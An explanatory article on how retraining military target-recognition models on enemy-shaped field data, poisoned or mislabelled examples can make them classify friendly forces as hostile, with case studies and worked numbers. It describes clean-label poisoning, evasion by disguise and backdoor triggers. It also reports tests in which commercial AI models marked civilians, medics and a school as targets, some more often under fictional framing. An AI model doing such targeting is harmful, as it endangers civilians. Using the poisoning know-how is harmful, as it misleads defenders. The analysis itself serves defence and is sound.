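# How retraining on enemy data can lead a learning system to treat friendly forces as hostile

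## What does it mean for a learning system to be trained against its own side?

Armed forces use machine-learning programs to find and identify vehicles, aircraft and installations in sensor images. These programs learn from example images, and engineers can keep training them after deployment on data gathered in use, either in batches or continuously. This is called field retraining. It helps a program keep up when the enemy changes equipment or tactics, but it also gives the enemy some influence over what the program learns, because the enemy decides much of what the sensors record. After such an update, the program may have a higher false-hostile rate, which is the share of friendly objects it classifies as hostile. The danger of a high rate is fratricide, or friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

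Fratricide is much older than machine learning. *Apache Helicopter Fratricide Incident*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a night in February 1991 when an American helicopter destroyed two American armoured vehicles with two missiles, killing two soldiers and wounding six. Retraining adds a way for such mistakes to get into software and stay there.

A hypothetical drone has a camera and an image classifier that sorts the vehicles below it into friendly and hostile. The enemy begins to drive trucks with the paint and markings of the drone's own side. The classifier labels them friendly, and analysts identify them only afterwards. Engineers add the pictures to the training data under the label "hostile" and retrain the model. The new version catches the disguised trucks but also flags real friendly trucks, because it now associates its own side's paint and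 markings with "hostile". This happens even though nobody mislabelled a picture or broke into a computer. Each part of the example has a counterpart in the research literature.

### Scores, boundaries and training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, each named by a label. The drone's model gives each vehicle a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, that is higher the more closely the vehicle resembles the hostile examples the model learned from. The system reports "hostile" when the score passes a decision threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, a truck that scores 0.85 counts as hostile and one that scores 0.75 does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch more disguised enemies, but it would also classify the second truck as hostile, even if it were friendly. The false-hostile rate can therefore jump without any learning, so a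 changed threshold is the first cause to rule out when it does.

The scores come from training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes two stages. In the training stage, an algorithm fits the model to a set of labelled examples, called the training set. In the deployment stage, the model makes predictions about new, unlabelled examples. Fitting means choosing the model's internal numbers so that the average of L(f(x), y) over the training set is as small as possible. Here x is a picture, y is its label, f(x) is the model's score, and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the score and label disagree more. The formula has no term for who arranged for x to be in the training set.

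Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training divides this space into a friendly region and a hostile region, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. Vassilev and colleagues note that most predictive models learn only this boundary. They have no separate description of a friendly truck that could stay fixed while the boundary moves, so an update meant for one group of vehicles can also change how the model classifies others.

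All of this assumes that the training data sufficiently represent what the model will meet in use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, states this assumption explicitly. Snow or a new type of vehicle will create a mismatch, called distribution shift. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) warned that vision systems behave unpredictably when shown something new and typically estimate their own certainty badly. Retraining in the field is the obvious remedy because it brings the training data back in line with current conditions. Even a force that worries about enemy influence therefore takes a risk if it never retrains.

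### Evasion, poisoning and adversarial training

An evasion attack fools a trained model while it is in use, without changing the model. The usual tool is an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model misclassifies it. Eckersley's paper shows a toy turtle whose markings lead vision systems to classify it as a rifle. Much of the research concerns alterations too small for a person to notice, but real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in academic papers. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise points to more practical and more effective techniques outside adversarial machine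 learning, so a simple measure such as painting a truck is a reasonable concern.

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data to change the model's later behaviour. Cinà and colleagues sort these attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack would make the drone's classifier worse at everything, while a targeted one would cause errors only on particular vehicles. A backdoor is a learned rule that changes the output only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a symbol on a roof.

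A disguised truck is an evasion attack while it drives beneath the drone, and it can also act as poison once its picture enters the training set, whether or not the enemy planned that far ahead. In clean-label poisoning, every inserted example has a label that a human checker would accept. Vassilev and colleagues consider this a realistic threat wherever attackers don't control the labelling, as when they submit malicious files to a security service and antivirus tools label them. The truck is a similar case, because its crew controls how it looks and an analyst correctly labels it "hostile".

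Adversarial training is a defence, not training by an adversary. Engineers generate adversarial examples and train the model on them with the correct labels, so that it learns to resist such inputs. Adversarial training is among the more durable defences known, although, according to Vassilev and colleagues, it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered data.

Retraining on correctly labeled pictures of the disguised trucks is, up to a point, the same as adversarial training. The difference is who chooses the examples. An engineer doing adversarial training can alter pictures of both friendly and hostile vehicles, so that the system gets examples from both sides of the boundary. In field retraining, the enemy chooses many of the examples, and the new batch may contain plenty of hostile trucks in friendly paint but hardly any friendly trucks in the same paint. Such a batch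 could misrepresent how often trucks in that paint are hostile, even if every label is correct.

An experiment with spam filters shows the same pattern as the drone example, with words in place of paint. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack, published by Nelson and colleagues in 2008, that used spam emails padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails went on to block more legitimate mail. The attackers knew the filter's algorithm and its training data, which a battlefield enemy may well not.

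### The loop in five steps

One bad update is harmful, but the larger worry is a five-step cycle in which each update creates the conditions for the next.

1. The enemy shapes what the sensor records, through disguise, through decoys, or simply by choosing where and when to appear. For this to matter, the enemy's vehicles must come to resemble friendly ones in some respect that the model uses. An enemy that only hides contributes very little.

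2. The drone records the encounter. Trouble starts if the recording favours the unusual. A system that saves every surprising engagement and discards a thousand routine passes over friendly convoys will build a training set out of the enemy's best performances.

3. A person, a later confirmed fact or the model itself supplies the label. Labels are scarce. An official of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Breaking Defense that even Google lacks enough labelled training data, and the outlet's own examples include telling an enemy tank from a decoy. Scarcity makes pseudo-labels attractive, meaning training labels that a model supplies in place of a person or a confirmed fact. The step fails if the label is wrong. It also fails, less visibly, if the label is right but no friendly counterexamples accompany it. Without provenance, the record of where an example came from and who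 labelled it, nobody can later tell which of these happened.

4. Engineers update the model, or it updates itself. In online learning the model changes with each new example or small batch while in use, which leaves little time for anyone to look. The harm requires the new examples to carry enough weight to move the boundary across real friendly vehicles. It also requires that the update gate, the set of tests and approvals a retrained model must pass before it replaces the one in use, is missing or fails to catch the change.

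5. The new model's decisions shape the next records. Suppose it marks a friendly truck as hostile, and the drone follows the truck and stores the footage under that label. If nobody corrects the entry, the next training set contains an error that the model produced, and the next model learns from it.

The first four steps are enough to cause a single harmful update. The fifth step allows the false-hostile rate to keep rising after the enemy has stopped using the disguise.

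The closest official parallel covers the first four steps and comes from factories and power plants. Operators there use detectors that watch sensor signals for signs of an attack, and they often retrain them on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe research attacks in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal, so the real attack later passes unnoticed. The detector accepts something hostile as harmless, which is the reverse of the drone's error, but in both cases the attacker exploits retraining. A real event of the same general kind involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users but learned offensive statements from them. Cinà and colleagues cite it as a case of poisoning in practice.

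### Three failures that look alike

At least three different faults can cause a drone to report a friendly truck as hostile. They need different repairs, but the report alone isn't enough to identify the fault.

A one-off deception may turn a learning system against its own side. Waltzman and Szayna's *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, opens with an imagined American tank brigade whose new vision-based targeting system uses drones as scouts. Enemy forces deceive the system into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire, and the tank crews shoot at their comrades two miles away. The brigade wins the battle but loses 6 soldiers, 5 tanks and 5 fighting vehicles to friendly fire. Waltzman and Szayna say they based the story on an actual event, which they do not name, in which the tanks had no automated vision. It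 may be the deadliest case in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*, a report of August 1991, in which six American soldiers died as two US armoured divisions manoeuvred around each other in rain and darkness. In the imagined version, the system is not retrained, so the deception leaves the model and its weakness unchanged.

Alternatively, the original training data may have had a gap. If an allied unit arrives with a vehicle that no training picture shows, the model still has to assign it to a category. The usual example is an old story about a tank-recognition program that failed outside its training conditions. Eckersley notes that the writer Gwern Branwen disputes that this ever happened, though the underlying problem is well documented. Adding more pictures, honestly labelled, will usually close such a gap.

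The third possibility is that the model has learned the wrong rule, such as "this paint means hostile". Waltzman and Szayna point out that operators may know what a system was meant to learn but cannot be sure what it has learned. An engineer who mistakes a wrong rule for a gap in the model's training will add more field data, which can make the problem worse if the enemy is still supplying that data.

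Keeping the old model helps to tell these causes apart. If the old and new versions both misclassify ordinary pictures of friendly trucks, the fault predates the update, and a gap or a wrong rule from the original training could explain it. If only the new version does, the update is suspect. If neither does, something about that scene probably caused the error, perhaps a deception. The comparison is less reliable in the field, because weather, tactics and equipment also change between versions.

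### How the worry developed

Eckersley's 2018 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, covers most of the elements of this problem, including data poisoning, objects missing from the training data, and systems that generate new training data through their own interactions with the world. The EFF web edition includes a note that unsafe military AI could mean systems "tricked into fratricide on a large and unprecedented scale". Eckersley did not combine these elements into a retraining loop. The feedback loops he feared run between the automated systems of rival militaries, which might start a war by accident. He still advised militaries to avoid machine learning in any application exposed to an adversary's input until defenders understand these attacks better, and that advice covers the drone.

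A year later, Waltzman and Szayna came closer to addressing systems that learn in service. Besides telling the tank story, they called for continuous testing of any system that adapts to its environment, to make sure it "has not gone off track". A conference paper from JAPCC (2022), a NATO-accredited centre for air power, then explicitly raised the possibility that an autonomous weapon could mistake friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones.

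More recent writing ties that error to corrupted training data. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, argues that the United States should poison its adversaries' systems and expect the same in return, including attacks that make target recognition misidentify friendly forces. Conti writes only that corrupted data may raise the likelihood of a misidentification, not that it will cause one. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, states the danger more flatly, as "false identifications leading to fratricide", and cites Conti's post among his sources for the claim. In discussing self-driving vehicles, he adds that fleets which keep learning from their deployed sensors are particularly exposed. The four real cases he presents concern a chatbot, public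 web datasets, an influence network and a model for dosing a blood thinner. The evidence for the military loop is indirect. Researchers have demonstrated parts of it separately, mostly in civilian systems, and no public case shows a targeting system going through all five steps.

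## How do targeting systems recognise friendly forces, and how are they updated?

Armed forces tell friend from enemy in two ways. In cooperative identification, friendly forces announce themselves, usually by radio. In non-cooperative identification, an observer judges an object from sensor data, whether or not its crew cooperates. The drone's image classifier is an example of the second kind, which uses most of the machine learning and in which an enemy's choice of paint can affect the result.

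### Radio replies and sensor images

The standard cooperative method for recognising friendly aircraft is "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that a station on the ground or in the air sends a signal to the aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder replies. IFF has five modes, including Mode 1, which uses an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, which uses an encrypted one. Ground forces also use position reporting, in which a vehicle finds its location by satellite navigation and transmits it, so it appears on other units' maps.

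Neither method learns from data. They check whether a reply matches the expected code, so repainting a truck makes no difference. Their weakness is that enemies aren't the only ones who don't reply. A friend with a broken transponder, an ally who never received the equipment, and a civilian in a van don't reply either. A system that counts silence as evidence of hostility can mistake all three for enemies.

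Non-cooperative methods identify an object without needing a reply from it. Radar measures the object's speed, height and direction, and some radars build an image from the echoes. Thermal cameras record heat, so a running engine stands out. Optical cameras record shape, colour and markings. Programmers can write rules for simple measurements, such as the speeds and descent angles typical of a missile. Images vary too much for that, so engineers usually train a model on labelled examples. In *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says such models learn to recognise targets from shapes and colours. Researchers also train models on radar images. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research papers, lists one in which a large vision-language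 model adapted to this task reportedly reached 98% accuracy, though the site marks the evidence as unverified.

A picture is better evidence of a vehicle's type than of its side. Both armies in Ukraine drive Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, and each has captured some from the other. A model that classifies vehicles as friendly or hostile therefore has to rely on markings, added armour or surroundings, and markings are among the easiest things for an enemy to copy. A drone would be safer if it checked each vehicle against position reports before reporting anything. A friendly truck with a working radio would then have some protection if the model wrongly scored it as hostile. How well this works depends on the equipment, as a well-documented accident shows.

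### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned to base from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, the system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

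The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track for IFF, got no response, and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

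Several safeguards were missing at once. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had found its Mode 4 working before the engines started. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all Coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications suite had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, two Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot (The Register, 2004).

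The Tornado case involved no enemy deception and no learning from data. A rise in friendly-fire incidents after a software update is therefore weak evidence of poisoning until investigators have ruled out broken transponders, missing codes and poor communications. The Board was able to examine the system's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A trained classifier can label targets as hostile just as broadly without any written rule for investigators to read, so they would have to find the fault through testing.

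### A test with a new viewpoint

Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test, dated to 2021 by Air Force Times, in which an experimental target-recognition program failed with no enemy involved. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at a slant. Engineers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which reports his account, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time.

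The 90% in the article's title was the program's own confidence, not an accuracy measured under the earlier conditions, although the program had reportedly performed well in them. A user who treated that confidence as accuracy would expect about 10 errors in every 100 identifications, when at 25% accuracy there would be 75.

A missile on its launcher has a long, recognisable profile from the side but looks more like a narrow strip from above. Training included few or no overhead pictures, so there was little or no data to fix where the decision boundary should run among them. These pictures can still receive high scores, because the score depends on which side of the boundary a picture falls and how far away, and an unfamiliar picture can fall a long way from the boundary. Raising the drone's decision threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would do little to prevent errors that score 0.9.

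The change in angle may not fully explain the failure, since the sensor and the number of missiles changed too. The engineering researcher Missy Cummings gives a more general explanation that covers all three changes. She says a model becomes brittle when its training data contain too much of one type of image or one vantage point and too little of the others. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of anything else, and Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to photograph from all sides. New footage from a war would fill some of these gaps, but only with the views that the enemy happened to allow.

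### How models in service get new data

Public information about updates is uneven. Armed forces and their suppliers readily disclose how much footage they hold, but the size of a collection doesn't indicate how often drones receive new models.

The best-known American system is Maven, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes as analysing satellite and geolocation data to identify targets. The software company Palantir was its main developer. According to *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, from benvanroo's personal newsletter, the vision models in a related search tool learned from at least four million labelled military objects, and as of 2024 Maven could perform four of the six steps from identifying an object to firing at it. The use of labelled objects suggests that engineers trained the models away from the battlefield, before use, but it doesn't show how often they update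 the data or retrain the models.

Maven now produces enough results that they could be used in later training. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day. The figure doesn't show whether imagery of those strikes has been used in training. The risk would extend beyond weapons that fire by themselves to tools that help people select and validate targets, because retraining the model in such a tool changes which vehicles the operator gets to consider. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argues that the public debate about fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from these tools.

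In Ukraine, the flow of data is much easier to see. The Reuters report describes OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. It began in 2022 as a way to show commanders all the feeds in their area on one screen. Its operators started storing the video only when they realised it might be useful. By the time of the report they had two million hours of it, and were receiving another five or six terabytes every day. A separate system run by the defence ministry, Avengers, collects video from drones and fixed cameras. The ministry has said that Avengers uses AI tools to spot 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, but it declined to give Reuters any information about the system, so outsiders can't check its retraining schedule, if it has a regular one.

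Some of this footage is now available in several countries. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports on a dataset from the company Enabled Intelligence for training AI drones. Mediafax's *Peste o jumătate de milion de ore de înregistrări*, a Romanian news report, says the material is labelled and available to authorised users in Ukraine and NATO countries, including the United States. The company says the footage comes from a real, complex war, not from simulation or a controlled environment. That is an advantage, given the Air Force test. But it also means that a disguise filmed once on a Ukrainian road could end up in the training data of several armies, including some that have never encountered the vehicle.

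Russia has built something similar. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report by Russian state media, quotes the defence ministry on a repository of processed combat video from drones. The ministry says more than 40 organisations use it to train neural networks, and some put the results into their own combat drones. If this is accurate, the Russian models are trained away from the battlefield and then deployed there. The ministry emphasises encryption and access controls. These may keep hackers out, but they don't prevent Ukrainian crews from changing what the drones film, for example by painting their trucks.

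Some of the drones involved already choose targets on board. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly has AI-based targeting. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a drone that reportedly selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Neither case shows a model that learned during flight. Ukrainian manufacturers told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to an operator.

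Public discussion of the US Army's targeting AI concerns speed more than learning. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes Scarlet Dragon as the Army's concept for using AI to accelerate missile, drone and artillery strikes, towards a rate of 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Such a rate would produce new records much faster than analysts could carefully label them. The rate does not show when or how often the Army retrains its models.

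The Ukrainian and Russian arrangements both look like batch retraining. Drones collect video, a central store keeps it, and developers elsewhere use it to train new versions. Neither arrangement provides evidence of online learning on a fielded weapon. Batch retraining at least leaves time to inspect the data, test the new version and complete any legal review it needs.

### Who or what supplies the labels

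Human analysts are the obvious source of labels, but they are expensive. They can compare an image with other intelligence, but many label only what they see in the frame. Companies that sell labelled footage do some of this work. According to Mediafax, Enabled Intelligence advertises that its labels remove much of the manual sorting and validation. A buyer who relies on such labels is trusting someone else's judgement about which vehicles were hostile.

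A drone operator's decision to strike could also serve as a label. But if the model suggested the target and the operator accepted it under time pressure, the label will be recorded as a human decision while adding very little independent information. The Patriot crew's decision would have been a label of this sort.

Battle damage reports have a similar limitation, because they can establish that something was destroyed but may not show whose it was. The White House claimed that all the targets in its count from Iran were legitimate military ones, although news organisations showed the destruction of civilian facilities. A training set that copied its labels from the official count would therefore contain errors even if every recorded explosion was real. No public evidence shows that anyone has built such a set.

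Formal investigations are more reliable but slower. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, from the British Parliament, includes a table of incidents from 2003. It lists 28 months for the inquiry into a British tank that fired on another, and 14 months for the inquiry into an American aircraft's attack on a British vehicle. If engineers retrained a model every month, about 28 versions could learn from a wrong label before the longer inquiry corrected it.

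Synthetic data avoids the delay. Developers generate pictures from real data or from a three-dimensional scene, and they know each vehicle's correct label because they placed it there. They can show friendly trucks from every angle and in the paint the enemy uses most, which would supply the friendly counterexamples that field data lacks. However, the method depends on developers guessing correctly what the enemy will do, and a rendered truck may differ from a real one in ways that affect the model's output but that a person wouldn't notice.

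The remaining source of labels is another model, which produces pseudo-labels quickly and cheaply. In 2026 an evaluation company reported evidence about how general-purpose models might behave when used this way.

### General-purpose models and civilian targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether 14 leading commercial AI models from eight developers would perform narrow tasks within a weapons system. There were three settings. In the first, models marked targets in drone images, most of them generated from a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. In the second, they reported whether people were visible in drone images, and each positive report led to a simulated strike. In the third, they marked military targets in real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. An American strike in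 February 2026 had killed more than 150 people at the school, most of them children.

Vals AI found that models "often" targeted civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers in the drone images. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79%. These percentages include responses that marked only soldiers or armoured vehicles, so they are not rates of civilian targeting. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 separate civilians in one scene, but this example doesn't show how many it marked on average.

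The school is a clearer measure because it was a civilian building, so any mark on it was an error. The researchers ran the task both as a plain request and framed as fiction. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports 32 trials for each condition, and the Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, from Albeu, gives results for seven models.

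| Model | Marked the school, plain request | Marked the school, fictional framing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

With 32 trials, the two figures for Opus 5.5 correspond to 22 and 23 marks, so the framing made almost no difference to that model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the number of marks went from 0 to 13. The zero is limited reassurance in such a small sample, because a model that marked the school 9% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of never marking it in 32 trials.

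The results are weak evidence of how accurate the models would be in military service. Vals AI did not set out to measure how accurately they pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how they would perform within US military procedures. In NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the evaluation assessed image recognition and not any real military operation, that the examples clearly broke the company's rules, and that more safeguards were coming. The Congressional Research Service, cited in 24tv.ua's *Это доступно каждому*, found that the Pentagon does not yet use frontier models, the most capable general ones, directly in autonomous weapons. The tests also did not measure a false-hostile rate, because they concerned civilian and military objects and not two opposing armies.

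General models matter for retraining because they can label an archive of video overnight, even though they are too slow and need too much computing power to guide a drone in real time. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers saw mass labelling of combat video, to produce training data for autonomous targeting, as the more immediate risk. According to Albeu, the concern is that small specialised models on board drones could pick up the larger model's mistakes about soldiers, medics and schoolchildren. This use is plausible, but none of the three tests trained a second model on the labels.

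Changing the annotator could also change a training set, even if the footage stays the same. Vals AI found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%, according to NDTV. Over the same period, xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. An army that upgraded its labelling model halfway through an archive could end up with two halves labelled to different standards. It would need records of the exact model version used for each label to find out why.

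In the second setting, the drone survey, the model saw an image of the strike's aftermath after each positive report. Albeu reports that GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in round 7 and Opus 5.5 in round 18, while five models continued to the end, after more than 30 rounds. The images did not make every model change its answers, so feedback alone may not correct an annotator. The survey did not test the five-step loop, however, because the models did not retrain between rounds.

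### Where an enemy can influence the data

Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) reports on a study in which AI scholars argued that bad data in commercial AI tools would put more civilians at risk, and that adversaries could easily game the tools. The table lists routes an adversary could use between the camera and the training set, none of which requires a break-in. Most of the routes are hypothetical, and the last column gives the nearest evidence for each.

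| Point of influence | What the enemy can do | Possible effect on the training data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Copy friendly paint and markings, or set out decoys | Correct "hostile" labels become attached to friendly-looking features | Scenario, with a counterpart in the spam-filter experiment |
| Time, place and angle | Appear only in certain conditions or to certain sensors | Some views contain many hostile vehicles and hardly any friendly ones | Scenario; the Air Force test shows the harm from unbalanced views |
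| Radio identification | Jam replies and position reports | Friendly vehicles lose the evidence that would have labelled them friendly | Scenario; the Tornado case shows the danger of a missing reply |
| Evidence after a strike | Remove wreckage, or leave misleading remains | A damage report supports the wrong label | Scenario |
| Public video | Publish selected or staged footage | Developers who collect online video add it to their archives | Scenario; Albeu reports that Vals AI took real drone footage from YouTube for its tests |
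| Automatic labelling | Try out disguises on a publicly available model | The labelling model repeats errors that the enemy has already found | Scenario; Vals AI documented errors, but no enemy exploited them |

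## How can retraining make a classifier label friendly forces as hostile?

An update can raise the false-hostile rate in three ways. The enemy may copy friendly vehicles so well that training on correctly labeled examples still raises the rate. Friendly vehicles may enter the training set labeled "hostile", by mistake or through sabotage. Or someone may alter a vehicle, or a picture of one, so that it gets the wrong label. The drone's numbers below are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Results from real experiments appear with the name of the study.

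An enemy can gain from false alarms even if nobody fires. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine-learning security, distinguishes attacks that make a system miss things from attacks that cause so many false alarms that users ignore the alerts or can't use the system at all.

### Correct labels on disguised enemies

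Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that learn from examples, adds up weighted pieces of evidence and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose the drone's model uses only two features: whether a vehicle has an enemy type of hull, and whether it carries the friendly marking. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

score = b + 2 × (enemy hull) − 4 × (friendly marking)

The constant b starts at 0. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where e is about 2.718, converts a score z into the probability p that the vehicle is hostile. A score of 0 gives 50%, and lower scores give less. A disguised enemy has both features, so it scores −2, which gives 12%, low enough for the disguise to work at this stage. A real friendly vehicle has only the marking, so it scores −4, which gives 1.8%.

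An analyst later identifies the disguised enemy and labels it hostile. Training then changes b and each weight by the following amount.

change = rate × (label − probability) × feature

The label is 1 for hostile and 0 for friendly, and b is treated as a weight whose feature is always 1. The rate, here 0.5, scales each correction. In the first update, the error is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The disguised enemy has both features, so b and both weights rise by half the error, 0.44. In the second update, on the same vehicle, the error is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, so all three rise by another 0.33.

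| Illustration | Before | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| b | 0 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Weight of enemy hull | 2 | 2.44 | 2.77 |
| Weight of friendly marking | −4 | −3.56 | −3.23 |
| Disguised enemy: score | −2 | −0.68 | 0.32 |
| Disguised enemy: hostile probability | 12% | 34% | 58% |
| Real friendly vehicle: score | −4 | −3.12 | −2.46 |
| Real friendly vehicle: hostile probability | 1.8% | 4.2% | 7.9% |

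The real friendly vehicle's probability of being labeled hostile more than quadruples, although the training data contained no friendly vehicles. It shares b and the marking with the disguised enemy, so the increases in b and the marking weight apply to it, but the increase in the hull weight does not. An image classifier has millions of weights instead of two, and nobody chooses what each one responds to, but training adjusts them with the same kind of correction.

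With a decision threshold of 80%, the drone would still report neither vehicle as hostile. After three more updates on the same picture, the model gives the disguised enemy an 84% probability of being hostile and the real friendly vehicle 17%. The first friendly vehicle to cross the threshold would probably be a captured tank that the drone's own side has repainted. It has the same combination of enemy hull and friendly marking as the disguised enemy, so this model also gives it 84%. A friendly truck with mud over its marking rises from 50% to 77%, close to the threshold.

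### How friendly examples change the result

Adding one real friendly vehicle, correctly labelled, to each update hardly helps. The model already gives that vehicle only a 1.8% chance of being hostile, so the error is tiny and leads to only a tiny correction. After two updates, the model gives the friendly vehicle a 7.5% chance of being hostile, compared with 7.9% without the added example.

The result is very different with 49 friendly vehicles for each disguised enemy. If the engineers sum the corrections from all 50 vehicles before each update, the 49 small errors of 0.018 add up to 0.88, which cancels the disguised enemy's error of 0.88. At first b and the marking weight barely move, and nearly all the learning goes into the hull weight, which separates the two groups. After two updates the disguised enemy has reached only 23%, while the friendly vehicle is at 1.7%. After nine updates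 the disguised enemy is at 59% and the friendly vehicle has fallen to 1.0%. Protecting friendly vehicles here slows the response to the disguise.

An experiment on ordinary photographs supports this. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) kept all 50,000 original training pictures from a standard set with ten classes and added between 9,000 and 50,000 altered ones with correct labels. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 92.37% before retraining and between 90.52% and 92.4% afterward, so retraining did little or no harm. The altered pictures came from the same classes as the originals, so the alteration was not evidence for any one class. In a field log full of hostile trucks in friendly paint, the paint can become evidence that a truck is hostile.

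The benefit of retraining in the same experiment was narrower than the accuracy figures suggest. In the best case, retraining cut the share of pictures on which one attack fooled the network from 82% to 13%. But when Thakur and colleagues created new adversarial examples against the retrained network, using two methods that require full access to it, the network failed 99% of the time. An enemy would rarely have such access to a drone's model, but retraining on old disguises may still be of little use against new ones.

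### Friendly vehicles labelled hostile

A wrong label on a real friendly vehicle does more damage per picture than a correctly labelled disguise. The starting model gives the vehicle a 1.8% probability of being hostile and the label sets the target at 100%, so the error is 0.98. Two updates raise the probability to 4.7% and then 11%, compared with 7.9% in the disguise example. The vehicle has no enemy hull, so the hull weight doesn't change and the model gets no better at recognising enemy hulls. Larger errors produce larger corrections, so the most obviously friendly vehicles cause the largest corrections when they are mislabelled.

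Whether a few such mistakes matter depends on how they are distributed. Suppose analysts have wrongly labelled five of 100 recordings of friendly vehicles as hostile. If the five are scattered at random, a model that fits the data well will give friendly vehicles in general about a 5% probability of being hostile, far below the threshold of 0.8. Now suppose the overall error rate is still 5%, but all five mistakes involve the same type of allied vehicle, and the log has only six recordings of that type. The model would then give that type about an 83% probability of being hostile, and the drone would report it as hostile almost every time.

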